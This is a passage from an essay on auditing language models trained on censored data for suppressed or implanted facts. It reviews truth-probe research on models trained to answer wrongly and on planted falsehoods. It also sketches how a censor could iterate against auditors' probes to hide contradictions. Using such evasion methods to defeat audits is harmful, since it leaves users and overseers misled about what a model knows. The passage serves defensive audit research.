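Labels from a compromised source would matter less if auditors didn't need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's activations for both. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true,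 p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for leaning towards one option. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions. These wrong answers reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

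Burns and colleagues noted that their method works only if a model can tell whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. A model trained on text with the relevant facts removed may be unable to tell.

Even when a model has learned the truth, CCS can find the official position instead, because a statement and its negation have opposite values under both. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss, so a probe that tracks whether the government says a statement is true can do as well as one that tracks whether it is true.

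The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers ran experiments to test whether training would find them. In one, they asked a model about the sentiment of movie reviews and added a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive" at random. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views covered.

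A government whose statements appear throughout the corpus could play the same role as Alice. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it predicts someone else would say.

### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results with labels. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, models given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

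The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful settings. When they trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. The model's activations therefore often contained the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needed no examples of untruthful answers. It learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones, which distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

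Each of these models had trained on both Alice's correct answers and Bob's errors, so the truth had to be present in them. A heavily censored corpus is more like one with Bob's answers and few or none of Alice's. A probe for Alice's answers would then have little to detect, and the unusual activations would come from any honest account that got past the censors.

### Newer tests of truth probes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that politics is an especially strong distraction. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods on political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political stance. The two labels were uncorrelated, so a method couldn't do well on one by tracking the other. The prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods, including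 probes trained on labelled examples from an easier task, sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes of one type.

On censored subjects, truth and political stance are usually correlated, so the two would be harder to separate than in this test.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed political opinions that have no correct answer with solutions to mathematics problems. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but the methods gave them scores about as confident as those for the mathematics. If facts missing from the training data have the same effect, a probe might return a confident score where the honest answer is "I don't know". The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no known answers to check the results against.

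*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes on four sets of questions started with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98 but got steadily worse as researchers made superficial changes to the statements' wording. The decline occurred in every model family tested. An official euphemism and a dissident's account of the same event may differ in almost every word, so a probe trained on one style could easily misjudge the other.

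Other results are more favourable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with few labels carried over reasonably well to other tasks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe on 16 models. Most performed much worse when given the activations for every token instead of only the last one, but sAwMIL performed consistently in both settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also did very well on political falsehoods, though these concerned well-known facts.

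These studies measure how well probes detect a model's knowledge, or how other features interfere with them. Better probes should help detect suppressed facts. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are more relevant to displaced facts, since their standard probe mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true.

### Whether inconsistency gives a falsehood away

One reason for optimism is that a false claim has to fit with everything else a model has learned. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the easiest to expose. Part of the stricter probe that detected them responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some of the implanted claims a little like hypotheticals.

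A contradiction might expose a political falsehood. Suppose a government denies that a flood killed anyone in a town. The January census counted 10,000 residents. Over the following year, officials recorded 150 births, 100 deaths and 50 more arrivals than departures, so the next census should have counted 10,100 people, but it counted 9,700. A model that had learned these figures could work out that 400 people were unaccounted for, though not that the flood had killed them.

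However, a model may detect a conflict and still resolve it in favour of the falsehood. In its reasoning about the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues' Qwen3-32B identified 350°F as common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F.

### A filter that anticipates the audit

A censor who expects an auditor to compare the figures can remove the contradiction, most simply by deleting the second census, which leaves the model with nothing to compare. The censor could also change the town's records to show 400 more departures. The town's figures would then add up, but no other town would show the 400 arrivals, so the censor would have to alter other towns' records or claim that the people had gone abroad.

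The effort needed to hide an event depends on how many records it affected. A flood changes insurance claims and school enrolments, whereas a secret order may have left only one document to destroy.

Experiments by Slocum and colleagues give some idea of how well this could work. For each false claim, they first wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, partly to settle awkward questions the claim would raise. For instance, if gravity followed a different law, a reader might wonder whether the year would still be the same length. Their documents then included supporting background along with the claim. The stricter probe missed most of the false claims about plausible recent events.

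Krestnikov found a related effect with mathematics problems. In models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, correct answers received about 55% of the probability when the wrong answers in the corpus were unpredictable. When the wrong answers followed a learnable rule, the correct answers' share fell to about 43%, less than the combined share of the wrong ones. Each correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer the rule produced, so the models hadn't fully adopted the falsehoods.

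A developer working with the censor could also use the auditor's tools to refine the censorship. The developer could train a model on the filtered corpus, then use truth probes and consistency questions to find the official claims that still look false by those tests. It could then delete whatever contradicts those claims, or add documents that explain the contradictions away, and train again. This attack is hypothetical, and repeating it with a large model would be expensive, but the developer could use smaller models to find many of the contradictions cheaply.

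If the filtering were perfect, the corpus would be the same as one from a world in which the official account was true, so neither a model's answers nor even a probe could distinguish the two cases.

Real censors are unlikely to get that far with a well-documented event. They would have to anticipate every question an auditor might ask and control text in other languages and countries. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some tests private and using records that were not public when the developer collected the corpus.

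Censors would also have to remove descriptions of their own work. If a model has learned that Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources on sensitive pages, it has evidence that those pages may be unreliable, even if its training data included no other account of the events they describe. The honest answer might then be that the available sources all repeat the government's version and that the model can't tell whether that version is true.
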